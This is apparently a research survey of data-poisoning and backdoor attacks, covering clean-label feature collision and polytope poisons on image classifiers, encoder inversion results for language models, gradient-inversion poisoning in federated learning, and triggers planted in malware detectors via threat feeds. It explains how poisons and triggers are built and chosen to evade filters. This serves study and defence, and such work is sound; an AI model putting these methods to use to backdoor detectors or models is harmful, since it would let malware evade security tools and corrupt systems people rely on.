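Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced the attack. The attacker picks one test image, the target t, such as an airplane that they want the classifier to call a frog. They then take an ordinary picture of a frog, the base b, and change its pixels slightly. The result is a poison p that still looks like the frog but has almost the same feature vector as the airplane:

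p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

A person who labels the poison sees a frog and labels it "frog". In feature space, the poison lies among the airplanes, so during training the classifier shifts its boundary to put it on the frog side. The target has nearly the same features, so it usually ends up on the frog side too. The attacker never alters the target image and doesn't need control over the labels.

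To find p, the attacker starts from the base and repeats two steps. The forward step moves the pixels in the direction that brings the features closer to the target's most quickly:

x̂ = x − λ∇‖f(x) − f(t)‖²

where λ is the step size. The backward step pulls the picture part of the way back towards the base, using the same weighted average as feature matching. The attacker needs the encoder's weights for the forward step but does not need to know the training data, which gradient canceling does require.

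Shafahi and colleagues first tried this on a frozen encoder, InceptionV3, which computes 2,048 features. They trained a head to tell dogs from fish using 900 pictures of each, and ran the attack 1,099 times, each with a different target. A single poison was enough every time. The classifier's overall accuracy fell from 99.5 percent by an average of 0.2 points, so a victim who monitored accuracy would have had little reason to suspect an attack. The attack still worked every time when they limited the change in each pixel to 2 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

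The perfect score is partly due to the small amount of training data. The head had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every example, including an oddly placed poison. Shafahi and colleagues say that attackers cannot generally expect 100 percent success. A head with many more examples than weights may leave the poison on the wrong side of the boundary, in which case the target is still classified correctly. Lu and colleagues' fine-tuning test used such a head, with about 5,000 weights and 50,000 photographs.

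The attack is much harder when the victim trains the encoder as well. Shafahi and colleagues continued training all the layers of a small network, already trained on CIFAR-10, on data that included one poison frog. Before this training, the poison's features overlapped with those of the target airplane. Afterwards, the poison was back among the frogs and the target was still among the airplanes. The boundary in the last layer had barely moved, whereas with the frozen encoder it had rotated by 23 degrees on average. The poison had relied on a flaw in the encoder's early layers, which training on the correctly labelled poison repaired. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) concludes more generally that the attack fails if the victim updates the feature extractor.

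Shafahi and colleagues got around this with a less subtle attack. They blended a faint copy of the target into each base image at 30 percent opacity and made 50 poisons from 50 different bases. The network often moved the target in with the poisons in feature space instead of learning to distinguish it from all 50. The attack got about 60 percent of target birds classified as dogs. For airplanes and frogs, it succeeded on 53 percent of random targets and 70 percent of the airplanes that the network had been least sure about. It failed when they left out any one of the blending, the variety of bases or the feature collision itself.

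### Why the target's features are within reach

The target's feature vector f(t) is realisable because the target is a real image. The features that Lu and colleagues optimised to ruin a head may not be, because gradient canceling can move them away from the features of any photograph.

An attacker who controlled the labels could add the target itself with the wrong label, as Shafahi and colleagues point out. The attacker has to search for an image only because an honest person will label it, so it must have the airplane's features without looking like an airplane. Feature injection would also add little for an attacker who controlled the labels, because with a frozen encoder, injecting f(t) with the label "frog" has exactly the same effect as adding the mislabelled airplane.

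The collision also doesn't have to be exact. If the classifier learns to label the poison as a frog, the attack succeeds whenever the target is closer to the poison than the poison is to the boundary. In the dog and fish tests, Shafahi and colleagues stopped searching once the two feature vectors were less than 3 units apart, the smallest distance between any two training images. Gradient canceling is stricter because the combined gradient of all the poisons has to offset the clean data's gradient.

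### When the attacker doesn't have the victim's encoder

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's encoder can train substitutes, make poisons that work on those, and hope that they also work on the real one. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* why collisions transfer badly. Different encoders arrange images differently, so a poison that sits next to the target in one feature space may be some distance from it in another. Matching a whole feature vector also imposes hundreds or thousands of constraints on each poison, and matching it in several encoders at once imposes more. To meet these constraints, the search often adds visible traces of the target to the poison image. When Zhu and colleagues made pictures of hooks collide with a picture of a fish, the fish's tail was visible in one poison and almost the whole fish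 in another.

They proposed surrounding the target with poisons instead of placing each one on top of it. Suppose an encoder computes one feature, and gives two poisons the values 2 and 6 and the target the value 4. Any cut-off that puts both poisons on the same side puts the target there too. With more features, the target has to be a weighted average of the poisons:

f(t) = Σ_j c_j f(p_j), where every c_j is at least 0 and they sum to 1

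The set of all such averages is called a convex polytope, which gives the attack its name. Zhu and colleagues proved that the target lies in the polytope if and only if every linear classifier that gives all the poisons the same label also gives the target that label. The attacker searches for poisons that come as close as possible to satisfying the equation in every substitute encoder. The weights can differ between encoders, so the target need not be in the same part of the polytope in each one.

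Zhu and colleagues tested this by trying to get one frog picture classified as a ship, using five poisoned ship pictures in a training set of 500 images. They used 18 substitute networks and eight victims, two of which had a design that none of the substitutes shared. With a frozen encoder, feature collision succeeded at most half the time against every victim, while the polytope attack succeeded about half the time or more against most of them. When the victim trained the whole network, the polytope attack almost never worked with a polytope only in the last layer's features. Building polytopes in several layers raised the success rate above 60 percent on victims whose design matched a substitute.

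Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, noticed that the search stops moving the target inward once it is just inside the polytope. The target therefore tends to end up near the edge, where a slightly different encoder may put it outside. They fixed all the weights at 1/k, where k is the number of poisons, so that the search brings the poisons' average close to the target. Fixing the weights also removed the slowest part of the calculation, which cut the time for 4,000 rounds from 1,002 minutes to 47. A version that averaged over random variations of each substitute raised the success rate by 7.44 points with a frozen encoder and 26.75 points when the victim trained the encoder. They also tried nine other sets of fixed weights to check that centering was responsible, and more even weights generally worked better.

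The attack's success also depended on how much the poisons could change. In a shorter run with five poisons, it succeeded 4.5 percent of the time when each pixel could change by 1 percent of its range, 33 percent of the time at 3 percent, and 40 percent of the time at 5 percent. Raising the limit to 30 percent of the range increased the success rate only to 43 percent. Adding more poisons helped more, raising the rate from 28 percent with three poisons to 58 percent with ten. Once the poisons can change a moderate amount, the main obstacle is probably the difference between the substitutes and the victim's encoder, rather than the limit on pixel changes.

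These attackers still knew quite a lot, because they trained their substitutes on the same images as the victim's encoder. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained the substitutes on different images from the same collection, both polytope attacks succeeded only 20 to 25 percent of the time.

Colliding poisons are easier to notice by their features than by looking at the images. A poisoned frog looks like a frog, but its nearest neighbours in feature space are airplanes. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) proposes that the victim discard training points whose labels disagree with those of their neighbours. To catch every bullseye poison, Aghakhani and colleagues had to discard 5 percent of the training set, although only 1 percent was poisoned. This check can also fail if the poisons outnumber the examples in the target's own class, because the poisons then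 become one another's neighbours.

### What a common benchmark found

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested these attacks under the same conditions to see how much the published success rates depended on favourable set-ups. They reproduced the original experiments as closely as they could and got success rates of 92 percent for feature collision and 88 percent for the convex polytope. When they switched to a more common training algorithm and added the usual random flipping and cropping of training images, the rates dropped to 51 and 19 percent. Both were below 20 percent when the victim's network had a different design from the attacker's.

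Flipping the target image from left to right cut the success rate of feature collision to 7 percent, because the attacker had aimed at the feature vector of the original image and the mirror image has a different one. This matters for attacks on physical objects, since photographs of the same object vary. Aghakhani and colleagues partly solved the problem by centering the poisons on the average features of several photographs. With five photographs of a car from different angles, the attack worked on 49.56 percent of photographs from other angles.

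Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that some supposedly clean poisons were visibly altered. In one example, feature collision had made a cat unrecognisable. Their benchmark therefore lets each pixel change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In the CIFAR-10 version, the victim uses a frozen encoder trained on other photographs and trains a head on 2,500 images, 25 of which are poisons. A separate test, in which the victim trains the whole network from scratch, includes *Witches' Brew* (2020), an attack that matches gradients instead of features. The table gives success rates in percent, including those on TinyImageNet, which has more classes.

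| Attack | CIFAR-10, known encoder | CIFAR-10, unknown encoder | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, known encoder | TinyImageNet, unknown encoder | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22.0 | 7.0 | 1.33 | 49.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Convex polytope | 33.0 | 7.0 | 0.67 | 14.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Bullseye polytope | 85.0 | 8.5 | 2.33 | 100.0 | 10.5 | 44.0 |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | 26.0 | – | – | 32.0 |

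With a known, frozen encoder, the bullseye attack needs to poison only 1 percent of the training data, with pixel changes that are hard to see. It probably does better than plain collision because only the average of the poisons has to match the target, so errors in individual poisons can cancel out. With an unknown encoder, no attack in the table succeeds much more than a tenth of the time. A determined attacker could probably do better, since the benchmark allows only one substitute encoder and Aghakhani and colleagues used 18. Even so, knowing the encoder clearly makes an attack much more likely to succeed.

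A targeted attack can also work without feature collision. The poisons in *MetaPoison* (2020), which do not share the target's features, lead the encoder to move the target towards the wrong class during training.

### Why some features are cheap and others out of reach

In feature collision, a small change to an image's pixels can move its feature vector from the region of frogs to the region of airplanes. Yet Lu and colleagues found that small changes usually could not produce the vectors that ruin a head. A simple approximation explains how both can be true.

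Near a given input x, a small change d alters the features by roughly a fixed matrix times d:

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + Jd

J is the Jacobian, a table of how quickly each feature changes as each pixel changes. Suppose there are only two pixels and two features, and

J = diag(10, 0.01)

so that each feature depends on one pixel. To raise the first feature by 0.1, the attacker changes the first pixel by 0.01, which nobody would see. To raise the second feature by 0.1, they would have to change the second pixel by 10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no valid image has such a change.

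If the attacker can change each pixel by at most 8/255, or about 0.03, they can move the first feature by about 0.3 in either direction and the second by about 0.0003. The reachable features form a narrow strip a thousand times as long as it is wide, so the attacker can easily reach a target along the strip but not one just beside it.

In a real encoder every feature depends on many pixels, but the singular value decomposition, a standard result in linear algebra, gives new axes for the pixels and the features so that J again has one stretching factor per direction. The smaller the factor, the more the attacker must change the pixels to move the features a given distance in that direction. The encoder with 3,072 inputs and 512 features has at most 512 such factors, so at least 2,560 independent pixel directions have almost no effect on the features. An attacker can use these to change how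 an image looks while barely changing its feature vector.

Training makes an encoder respond to the differences between kinds of image, so a small change to a frog image can probably move its features toward an airplane's. Nothing similar makes it easy to move features in the directions that gradient canceling needs.

The approximation holds only close to x. J changes as the picture changes, so these searches take many small steps and recalculate J each time. Shafahi and colleagues took 12,000 steps in one of their CIFAR-10 tests. A search can stall even though a suitable picture exists somewhere else, so a failed search doesn't prove that a feature is out of reach. Some features, however, are provably out of reach. For example, many encoders end with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so no image can give them a feature with a negative value.

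### Recovering an input and producing a feature

People use "inversion" for two tasks. One is to recover the input behind a genuine feature vector, as someone might do with stolen data. That input certainly exists, and it is the only possible answer if the encoder is injective, meaning that different inputs always have different feature vectors. The other is to find an input that produces an invented feature vector, as a poisoner may need to do. Such an input is guaranteed to exist for every vector only if the encoder is surjective, meaning that every vector comes from some input.

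The encoder in the earlier worked example, f(x) = 4x with x between 0 and 1, is injective but not surjective. Only an input of 0.75 produces a feature of 3, and no permitted input produces a feature of 54. If x could be any number, the same formula would be surjective, and the attacker could produce 54 with an input of 13.5. Whether a vector is realisable therefore depends on the permitted inputs as well as the encoder.

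*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely leave a decoder-only transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, in different internal states. The distance between the two states is a function of the model's weights, so smooth that it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The paper rules out the first possibility by finding weights for which the distance is not zero. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore have zero probability of being in that set, and ordinary training does not move them into it.

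Nikolaou and colleagues also compared 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, in six models and found no two with the same state. Their recovery algorithm, SipIt, reconstructs a prompt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It tries possible first tokens until one produces the observed state, then moves on to the second, so it needs the internal state at every position, not just the last. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each. Injectivity guarantees that a single right answer exists, but *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that the hard part is computing it efficiently.

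Nikolaou and colleagues leave the question open for vision transformers, and image encoders may well behave differently. Feature collision works because two pictures that look nothing alike can have almost the same features. Injectivity would not prevent this, since it rules out only identical feature vectors, not very similar ones. Attempts to recover images from their features have had mixed results. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) found that much less of an image's structure could be recovered from models with a separate vision encoder than from models without one. In *Readout Representation* (2025), reconstructions from CLIP's features were unstable and often came out as a single colour.

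The results on surjectivity seem to contradict each other. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved that many standard parts of modern networks, and whole transformers made from them, can almost always produce any output. Many transformer layers have the form

g(x) = h(LN(x)) + x

where LN rescales its input to a limited size and h can be any continuous function. Because LN(x) is limited, h(LN(x)) never exceeds some maximum size M. To produce a chosen output y, one needs an x equal to y − h(LN(x)). The right-hand side is continuous and always stays within a ball of radius M + ‖y‖, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such an x exists.

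By contrast, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) studied steering, in which researchers add a chosen vector to a language model's internal state to change its behaviour. Their paper, *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proves that, almost surely, no prompt produces the resulting state. There are only countably many prompts, so the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one of them almost never produces another. The proof covers both random vectors and vectors computed from the model's own states, which are the ones usually used.

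The two results are compatible because they allow different inputs. Jiang and Haghtalab let the input be any list of numbers of any size, which they say is unlike typical language model use, where the user can only supply text. They found an input of this kind that made GPT-2 produce a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article published years after the model was trained. Mishra and colleagues allow only real prompts. The disagreement over feature-space poisoning also depends on which inputs the attacker can supply.

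Neither theorem establishes whether a real image can produce a chosen feature in an image encoder. Jiang and Haghtalab mostly consider networks with as many outputs as inputs, but an image encoder usually has far fewer outputs than inputs. Their theorem also shows only that a suitable input exists, not that anyone could find it in a reasonable time. Mishra and colleagues prove that no prompt matches a steered state exactly. They leave approximate matches to future work, though a close match is enough for a poisoner.

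Their experiments on three small language models give some evidence of how close steered states are to natural ones. SipIt recovered the original prompts from natural states but failed at the first token on every steered state, because no token came near enough. When they forced it to choose the nearest token each time, it usually reproduced the original prompt, and the model responded to that prompt as it would without steering. Putting worked examples before the prompt, which can also get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, moved the internal states further from the steered ones. A better search might still find a match, but the steered states do not appear to be close to those produced by any ordinary prompt.

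A related problem affects the decoder that Lu and colleagues trained to turn features into pictures. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) warns that such a decoder can produce implausible images when altered features fall in a region that its training barely covered. A decoder outputs a picture for any vector, even if the encoder would not map that picture back to the same vector.

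### The same problem with gradients

In federated learning, participants train a shared model on their own data and send the resulting gradients to a central server. A dishonest participant can send any gradient, whereas someone who can only contribute data is limited to gradients that some data would produce. Researchers have argued about whether the more powerful attacker is realistic, as they have for feature-space attacks.

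Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, argued that the difference between manipulating gradients and poisoning data matters less than it seems. They studied personalised federated learning, in which each participant has their own model but benefits from the others' data. They proved that an attacker can reproduce any gradient attack with poisoned data, provided the system reliably learns a good model for each participant who supplies enough honest data.

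*Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, explains how the attacker builds the data. The attacker chooses a target model, generates random inputs, and labels each one with the answer that model would give. The result looks like an honest participant's data, so a system that learns well from honest data will learn the attacker's model. Because the attacker chooses the labels freely, almost any inputs will do, which avoids the difficulty of inversion. The attacker can't do this when somebody else labels the data.

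The equivalence between data poisoning and gradient attacks is also harder to apply to neural networks. The earlier proofs covered convex problems, where any local minimum is also a global one. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, note that when Farhadkhani and colleagues considered a neural network, their attacker altered the embeddings at its last layer. This amounts to attacking a linear classifier. The attacker was in effect injecting features, so the argument for equivalence relied on a kind of access that is in dispute.

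Bouaziz and colleagues tried to close this gap with actual images. At each step of training, their attacker calculates the clean gradient on a separate set of similar data, then designs a malicious one, for example one large enough to reverse the average so that the model gets worse instead of better. The attacker then searches for an image and a label whose gradient is as close as possible to the malicious one, and adds them to the data for that step. The search method comes from privacy attacks that reconstruct people's training data from gradients. Those attacks always have a solution because real data produced the gradient, but there may be no image and label that produce the malicious gradient.

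The search is likely to do badly for two reasons. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers to adjust, while a gradient has one number for every weight in the network, often millions, so the images can produce only a small fraction of all possible gradients. As in gradient canceling, the poisons also need very large gradients because there are few of them.

Bouaziz and colleagues found that poisoned data was generally less effective than sending malicious gradients directly, but did just as much harm in the worst cases. Poisoning as little as 1 percent of the data reduced a network's accuracy to that of random guessing, a far larger effect than Lu and colleagues achieved by poisoning 3 percent with normal-looking photographs. For their main result, Bouaziz and colleagues restricted the attacker to valid images, with whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255.

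The attacker had two important advantages, however. The images had to be valid but didn't have to show anything recognizable, and the attacker could give them any label. The attacker also saw the model's current weights at every step and could respond with new poisons, while Lu and colleagues' attacker had to prepare all the poisons before training began. A participant in federated learning can often see the current weights, because the server sends out the updated model in each round, but someone who posts pictures online and waits for a company to collect them can't.

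## Malware detectors: feature values that must become working programs

A few wrong bytes can stop a program from starting, whereas an image with calculated pixels is still a valid image even if it shows nothing recognisable. Detectors of malware (malicious software) are therefore a hard test of whether an attacker can turn a harmful feature vector into a real input. They are also unusually exposed to poisoning, because security companies train them partly on files that strangers submit.

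### From a program to a list of numbers

Many antivirus products include a static detector, which examines a program's file without running it. Researchers often use EMBER, a public dataset and set of tools that turn any Windows program into a list of numbers. According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), the numbers include the file's size, how many functions it imports and exports, the version numbers in its header and a histogram of its byte values. *RawMal-TF* (2025) also lists the sizes and permissions of the file's sections (the blocks of code and data that make up a Windows program) and counts of items such as web addresses and file paths. The list has 2,351 numbers in the first version of EMBER, 2,381 in the second and 2,568 in the version released with the 2024 data.

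Connors and Sarkar (2022) point out in *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* that several groups of features rely on hashing. Programs can import far too many different functions for each to have its own feature, so EMBER uses a hash function to assign each name to one of a fixed number of counters. Unrelated names can share a counter, and nobody can tell from a counter's value which names raised it.

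An attacker who edits feature values directly can easily create a vector that no program could have. For example, if one feature counts a program's sections and another counts its writable sections, a vector with two sections and five writable ones is impossible. Other conflicts are harder to spot. Adding a web address to a file raises the count of web addresses, but it also changes the byte histogram and often the file size, so an attacker who changes only the count produces a vector that doesn't match the modified file.

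### The problem space

Researchers call the set of real programs the "problem space", as opposed to the feature space. The inverse feature-mapping problem is to find a program that has given feature values, just as inversion finds an image. It is usually harder than inverting a neural encoder, because EMBER's features are not differentiable, so the attacker can't use gradients to calculate how to change the file.

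*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out the requirements for modifying a program. The attacker needs an automatic way to make the change, and may be able to add code but not remove it. The program must still do what it did before. It should look like genuine software to an analyst who opens it, and the change should survive routine processing, such as the removal of code that never runs. The paper is about evasion, in which the attacker disguises malware after the detector has been trained, but an attacker who poisons the training data with real files faces the same requirements. A backdoor attacker must meet them for both the benign programs used as poison and the malware released later, because both have to carry the trigger.

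Meeting these requirements usually changes features that the attacker didn't mean to change. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. If z is the original program, x its feature vector, δ the change the attacker wants and T the modification they make, then

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where φ is the software that computes the features and η is the side effects. Suppose a detector adds up a weight for each feature an app has and reports malware if the total is above zero. A malicious app scores 0.4, and the attacker wants to add a feature with a weight of −0.5. In feature space this works, because the score becomes −0.1. But the code that produces this feature also needs a permission with a weight of 0.2 and a function call with a weight of 0.1. The real app scores 0.2, and the detector still catches it. Side effects can also help the attacker, and in general the attacker can't calculate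 them exactly in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues proved that if no feature-space attack exists within the limits that real programs obey, no real attack exists either, because the feature vector of any successful program would itself be a successful feature-space attack. They also proved that a feature-space attack guarantees a real one if the attacker can change every feature by any permitted amount without side effects. Attackers can do this with the pixels of an image but rarely with the features of a program. They may still be able to do it for a few program features, and can then restrict the attack to those.

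A feature-level experiment is therefore more conclusive when the attack fails than when it succeeds, provided that the search for an attack was thorough. A successful attack does not show that anyone could build a working program with those feature values.

Pierazzi and colleagues built actual programs by modifying malicious Android apps. They inserted code copied from benign apps behind conditions that are practically never true, so the code affects the features but does not run. Every malicious app that they managed to modify evaded the detector. Their software failed on 10.5 to 26.7 percent of the apps, depending on the version of the attack, and they blame these failures on bugs in a research tool. They also attacked a hardened detector that forces an attacker to change many more features. The apps that evaded it looked about as ordinary as the others in size and other statistics, because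 one piece of copied code can change many features at once. Counting changed features can therefore overstate how hard an attack is.

### Poisoning through threat feeds

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) studied a backdoor that an outsider could plausibly plant. Security companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs to train a good detector, and benign software is so varied that they struggle to collect enough of it themselves. Many buy or download files from threat feeds, services where anyone can submit a program. The feed labels each file according to the verdicts of a pool of antivirus engines.

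Severi and colleagues' attacker can supply files but cannot control their labels. The attacker therefore adds a trigger, a particular set of feature values, to benign programs and submits them. The engines correctly label these programs benign. A detector that trains on enough of them learns to treat the trigger as a sign of benign software, and the attacker then adds the same trigger to malware.

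To choose the trigger, the attacker uses SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction into contributions from each feature. A positive contribution pushes the prediction towards malware and a negative one towards benign. Severi and colleagues tried two approaches:

- **Independent selection** takes the features with the most influence overall, then picks a value for each one separately. The value is either one that is rare in the data or one that does little to push the prediction either way. The trigger stands out, so the model learns it easily.
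- **Combined selection** takes the feature that points most strongly towards benign and a common benign-looking value for it. It then discards every program without that value and repeats the process on the rest. The resulting combination already occurs in real benign programs, so the trigger blends in.

Even the attacker with free control of the features could use only values that appear in benign programs. This limit rules out absurd individual values but not impossible combinations. With independent selection, three or four features were usually enough to produce a combination that no program in the data had.

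### From 2,351 features to 17

Severi and colleagues then wrote a tool to put the trigger into real Windows programs, but found most of the features unusable. They discarded every feature they classed as hash-based, which left 35. Some of these depend on one another, as the two section counts do, and removing the conflicts left 17.

One general-purpose tool could change only these 17 features, but a more determined attacker could perhaps change more. Severi and colleagues rejected hashed features because it is hard to work backwards from a hash to a name. But with few counters, an attacker could probably find a name that maps to a given counter by trial and error. Setting many counters to exact values at once without breaking the program would be much harder.

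The table shows the effect on LightGBM, a detector made of decision trees, when 6,000 of the 600,000 training programs (1 percent) are poisoned. Success is the share of malware with the trigger that the poisoned detector labels benign, counting only malware that a clean detector catches.

| How the attacker chose the trigger | 16 features, free choice from 2,351 | The 17 alterable features |
|---|---|---|
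| Independent, low-influence values | 99.98% | 44.20% |
| Independent, rare values | 99.83% | 40.65% |
| Combined | 99.94% | 16.80% |

The triggers are almost the same size, so the loss comes from which features the attacker can use, not how many. A neural network was harder to poison even without the restriction, and the restriction's effect varied more. Success with rare values fell only from 66.48 to 59.01 percent, while success with combined selection fell from 88.91 to 15.43 percent.

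Severi and colleagues describe the attack as "slightly decreased" by the restriction, which is hard to reconcile with most of these figures. Their results vary between experiments, however. In another test on LightGBM with the same 17 features, an attacker who could only query the model succeeded 55.38 percent of the time. They call that slightly weaker than an attack with full access, so full access must sometimes have given better results than the table shows. They also report that doubling the poison to 2 percent restored roughly the success that the unrestricted attacker had at 1 percent, so the restricted attack still worked but needed more poison.

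The attack weakened further when the attacker knew less about the victim. In this setting, the attacker was limited to the 17 features, a substitute model and a fifth of the training data, and used the stealthier combined selection. The attack lowered LightGBM's accuracy on triggered malware by only about 10.8 percent at 1 percent poisoning and 40 percent at 4 percent.

The amount of poison needed is a practical obstacle too. To poison one percent of a training set of 10 million programs, an attacker would have to alter and submit 100,000 files and hope that the company collects them all. They could automate much of this, but so many submissions with the same trigger might attract attention.

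### How many altered programs still ran

Severi and colleagues tried to put the triggers into 100 benign and 100 malicious programs, then ran the results in a sandbox, an isolated system that monitors what a program does. With the LightGBM trigger, the tool altered 75 of the benign programs. The sandbox classified all 75 as benign, and the verdicts of two commercial antivirus engines did not change for any of them, so these programs would very likely have kept the benign label that the attack needs.

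Malware did worse. The sandbox recognised 93 of the 100 malicious programs before any changes, 47 with the LightGBM trigger and 44 with the neural network's trigger. Some programs could not be given the trigger at all. Of those that could, between 61 and 66 percent still behaved maliciously. A few of the rest may have worked undetected, since each program ran for at most two minutes and the sandbox had missed seven even before the changes.

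More than 90 percent of the failures to insert a trigger occurred because the program was already too large. The LightGBM trigger includes a file size of exactly 1,202,385 bytes, and the tool can pad a smaller program to that size but can't shrink a larger one. The value is valid, and at least one benign program in the data has it, but many other programs can't be modified to match it.

Severi and colleagues argue that these rates are enough for a real attacker, who needs only a small share of the available programs and could write new ones to fit the trigger. That seems right for the poison, since benign programs are plentiful and the attacker can discard any that don't fit. It is less clear for the malware. A criminal with one program to protect can test it with the trigger and choose different values if it breaks, but must do so before the poisoning begins.

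They also tested the attack on PDFs and Android apps. On a collection of 10,000 PDFs, poisoning 1.5 percent of the training data lowered the detector's accuracy on triggered malware to 21.09 percent on average. On Android apps, poisoning 2 percent of the training data with a trigger of 30 features, out of more than 545,000, lowered it to 42.9 percent. The Android attack could only add hardware components and permissions to the list that each app declares, and each addition takes a one-line change. How many features an attacker can change depends heavily on the file format.

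### Whether a defender would notice the trigger

Of the filters Severi and colleagues tried against the poison, the most successful was Isolation Forest, which flags points that are easy to separate from the rest. It found all 6,000 poisons from both kinds of independent selection, but also removed between 11,000 and 16,000 of the 300,000 clean benign programs. It worked only when the defender first narrowed the data to the 32 most important features. On the full set, it found about 1 percent of the poisons.

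Combined selection almost completely avoided the filter, which caught 204 of the 6,000 poisons for LightGBM and 175 for the neural network. But with the 17 alterable features, the trigger it produced worked on only about 16 percent of malware. At 1 percent poisoning, the attacker had to choose between a trigger that worked fairly often and one that the filter mostly missed.

### Jigsaw Puzzle

*Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) avoided part of this trade-off by having the attacker protect only their own family of malware, since malware authors have little reason to protect anyone else's. The trigger works only in combination with features that this family already shares. The detector should still flag other malware that contains the trigger, which leaves less of a trace in the model for a defender to find.

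They worked with 149,534 Android apps, described by 10,000 binary features, and poisoned only 0.1 percent of the training data. They began in feature space, then repeated the attack for three malware families with triggers made from real code taken from benign apps, as Pierazzi and colleagues had done. They found suitable code for 2,171 of the 10,000 features, chose the pieces with the fewest side effects, and added the remaining side effects to the trigger.

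| Malware family | Trigger size, feature space | Trigger size, real code | Success, feature space | Success, real code | Other malware let through, feature space | Other malware let through, real code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 20 | 31 | 97.9% | 92.5% | 23.4% | 13.3% |
| Leadbolt | 18 | 6 | 92.7% | 79.1% | 8.7% | 4.1% |
| Tencentprotect | 23 | 53 | 95.4% | 92.0% | 50.0% | 41.8% |

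The losses are much smaller than in Severi and colleagues' study. Side effects more than doubled the size of Tencentprotect's trigger, but its success rate fell by only 3.4 percentage points. Leadbolt's fell the most, probably because many features in its original trigger had no matching code, which shrank the trigger to six features. In all three families, the trigger made from real code let through less of the other malware than the original trigger did, as the attacker wants.

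The studies differ partly because copied code can produce features that nobody could set one at a time. Severi and colleagues needed features they could change independently, which left fewer than 1 percent of EMBER's features. Yang and colleagues could use more than a fifth of theirs because they accepted side effects and included them in the calculation. Android apps are probably also easier to extend than Windows programs, and Yang and colleagues say a similar tool for Windows would take extensive engineering.

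Jigsaw Puzzle's triggers were also hard to detect. MNTD, a defence that trains one model to recognise whether another contains a backdoor, scored 0.919 against the stealthiest version of Severi and colleagues' attack, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the same settings, it scored between 0.518 and 0.545 against Jigsaw Puzzle in feature space, and between 0.514 and 0.524 with real code.

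These results assume the attacker has the full training data and a local model of the same design as the victim's. When Yang and colleagues gave the attacker a tenth of the data, success in feature space stayed at 95.0 percent for Mobisec but fell to 49.4 percent for Tencentprotect. Their main results for real code measure how the detector classifies the apps, but not how many modified apps still worked, which Severi and colleagues did count for Windows.

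### Seventeen features and no programs

In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (October 2026), Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues returned to Windows programs. They kept the trigger's features fixed and asked how much the choice of values matters. Following earlier work, they used only features that an attacker could plausibly change, which meant 17 of 2,381 in EMBER's 2018 data and 19 of 2,568 in the 2024 data. The 2024 data consists of the 64-bit Windows programs from *EMBER2024* (2025), a collection of more than 3.2 million files in six formats.

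They also compared poisoning benign programs chosen at random with poisoning those whose features most resemble malware's. The table shows the results for LightGBM at 1 percent poisoning. Each cell gives the attack's success rate, followed by the share of poisons that Isolation Forest found.

| Trigger values | 2018, random | 2018, malware-like | 2024, random | 2024, malware-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
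| Rare values | 77.71% / 100% | 97.94% / 100% | 15.74% / 100% | 99.14% / 100% |
| Combined selection | 46.87% / 0.08% | 86.86% / 0% | 7.24% / 1.23% | 72.34% / 2.57% |
| Low-influence values that occur together | 28.75% / 3.63% | 79.33% / 1.13% | 11.38% / 2.81% | 98.85% / 10.34% |
| High values (95th percentile) | 45.55% / 26.33% | 93.74% / 6.33% | 9.71% / 22.79% | 92.73% / 29.09% |

The attack's success depended heavily on which programs the attacker poisoned. On the 2024 data, no method of choosing values succeeded more than 18 percent of the time when the attacker poisoned random programs. With the same rare values, the success rate rose from 15.74 percent on random programs to 99.14 percent on malware-like ones. This is probably because an ordinary benign program has plenty of other features that explain its label, so the model can learn the label without the trigger. When a program looks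 like malware but is labeled benign, training pushes the model to rely on the trigger.

With malware-like programs, an attacker faces a weaker trade-off between success and stealth. Attacks using low-influence values that occur together succeeded 98.85 percent of the time on the 2024 data, and the filter found only about a tenth of the poisons. Another filter, HDBSCAN, did better against the two methods in the table's last rows, finding between 26.50 and 43.70 percent of the poisons. Each result is an average of only three runs, and some varied a lot. The 79.33 percent in the table has a standard deviation of almost 19 points.

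Utomo and colleagues state that they worked in feature space and did not modify any programs. Limiting the trigger to 17 or 19 features still makes their results more informative than an attack on all 2,381 would be. It shows that the backdoor doesn't depend on features that an attacker would have great trouble controlling, and it allows a fair comparison between methods of choosing values.

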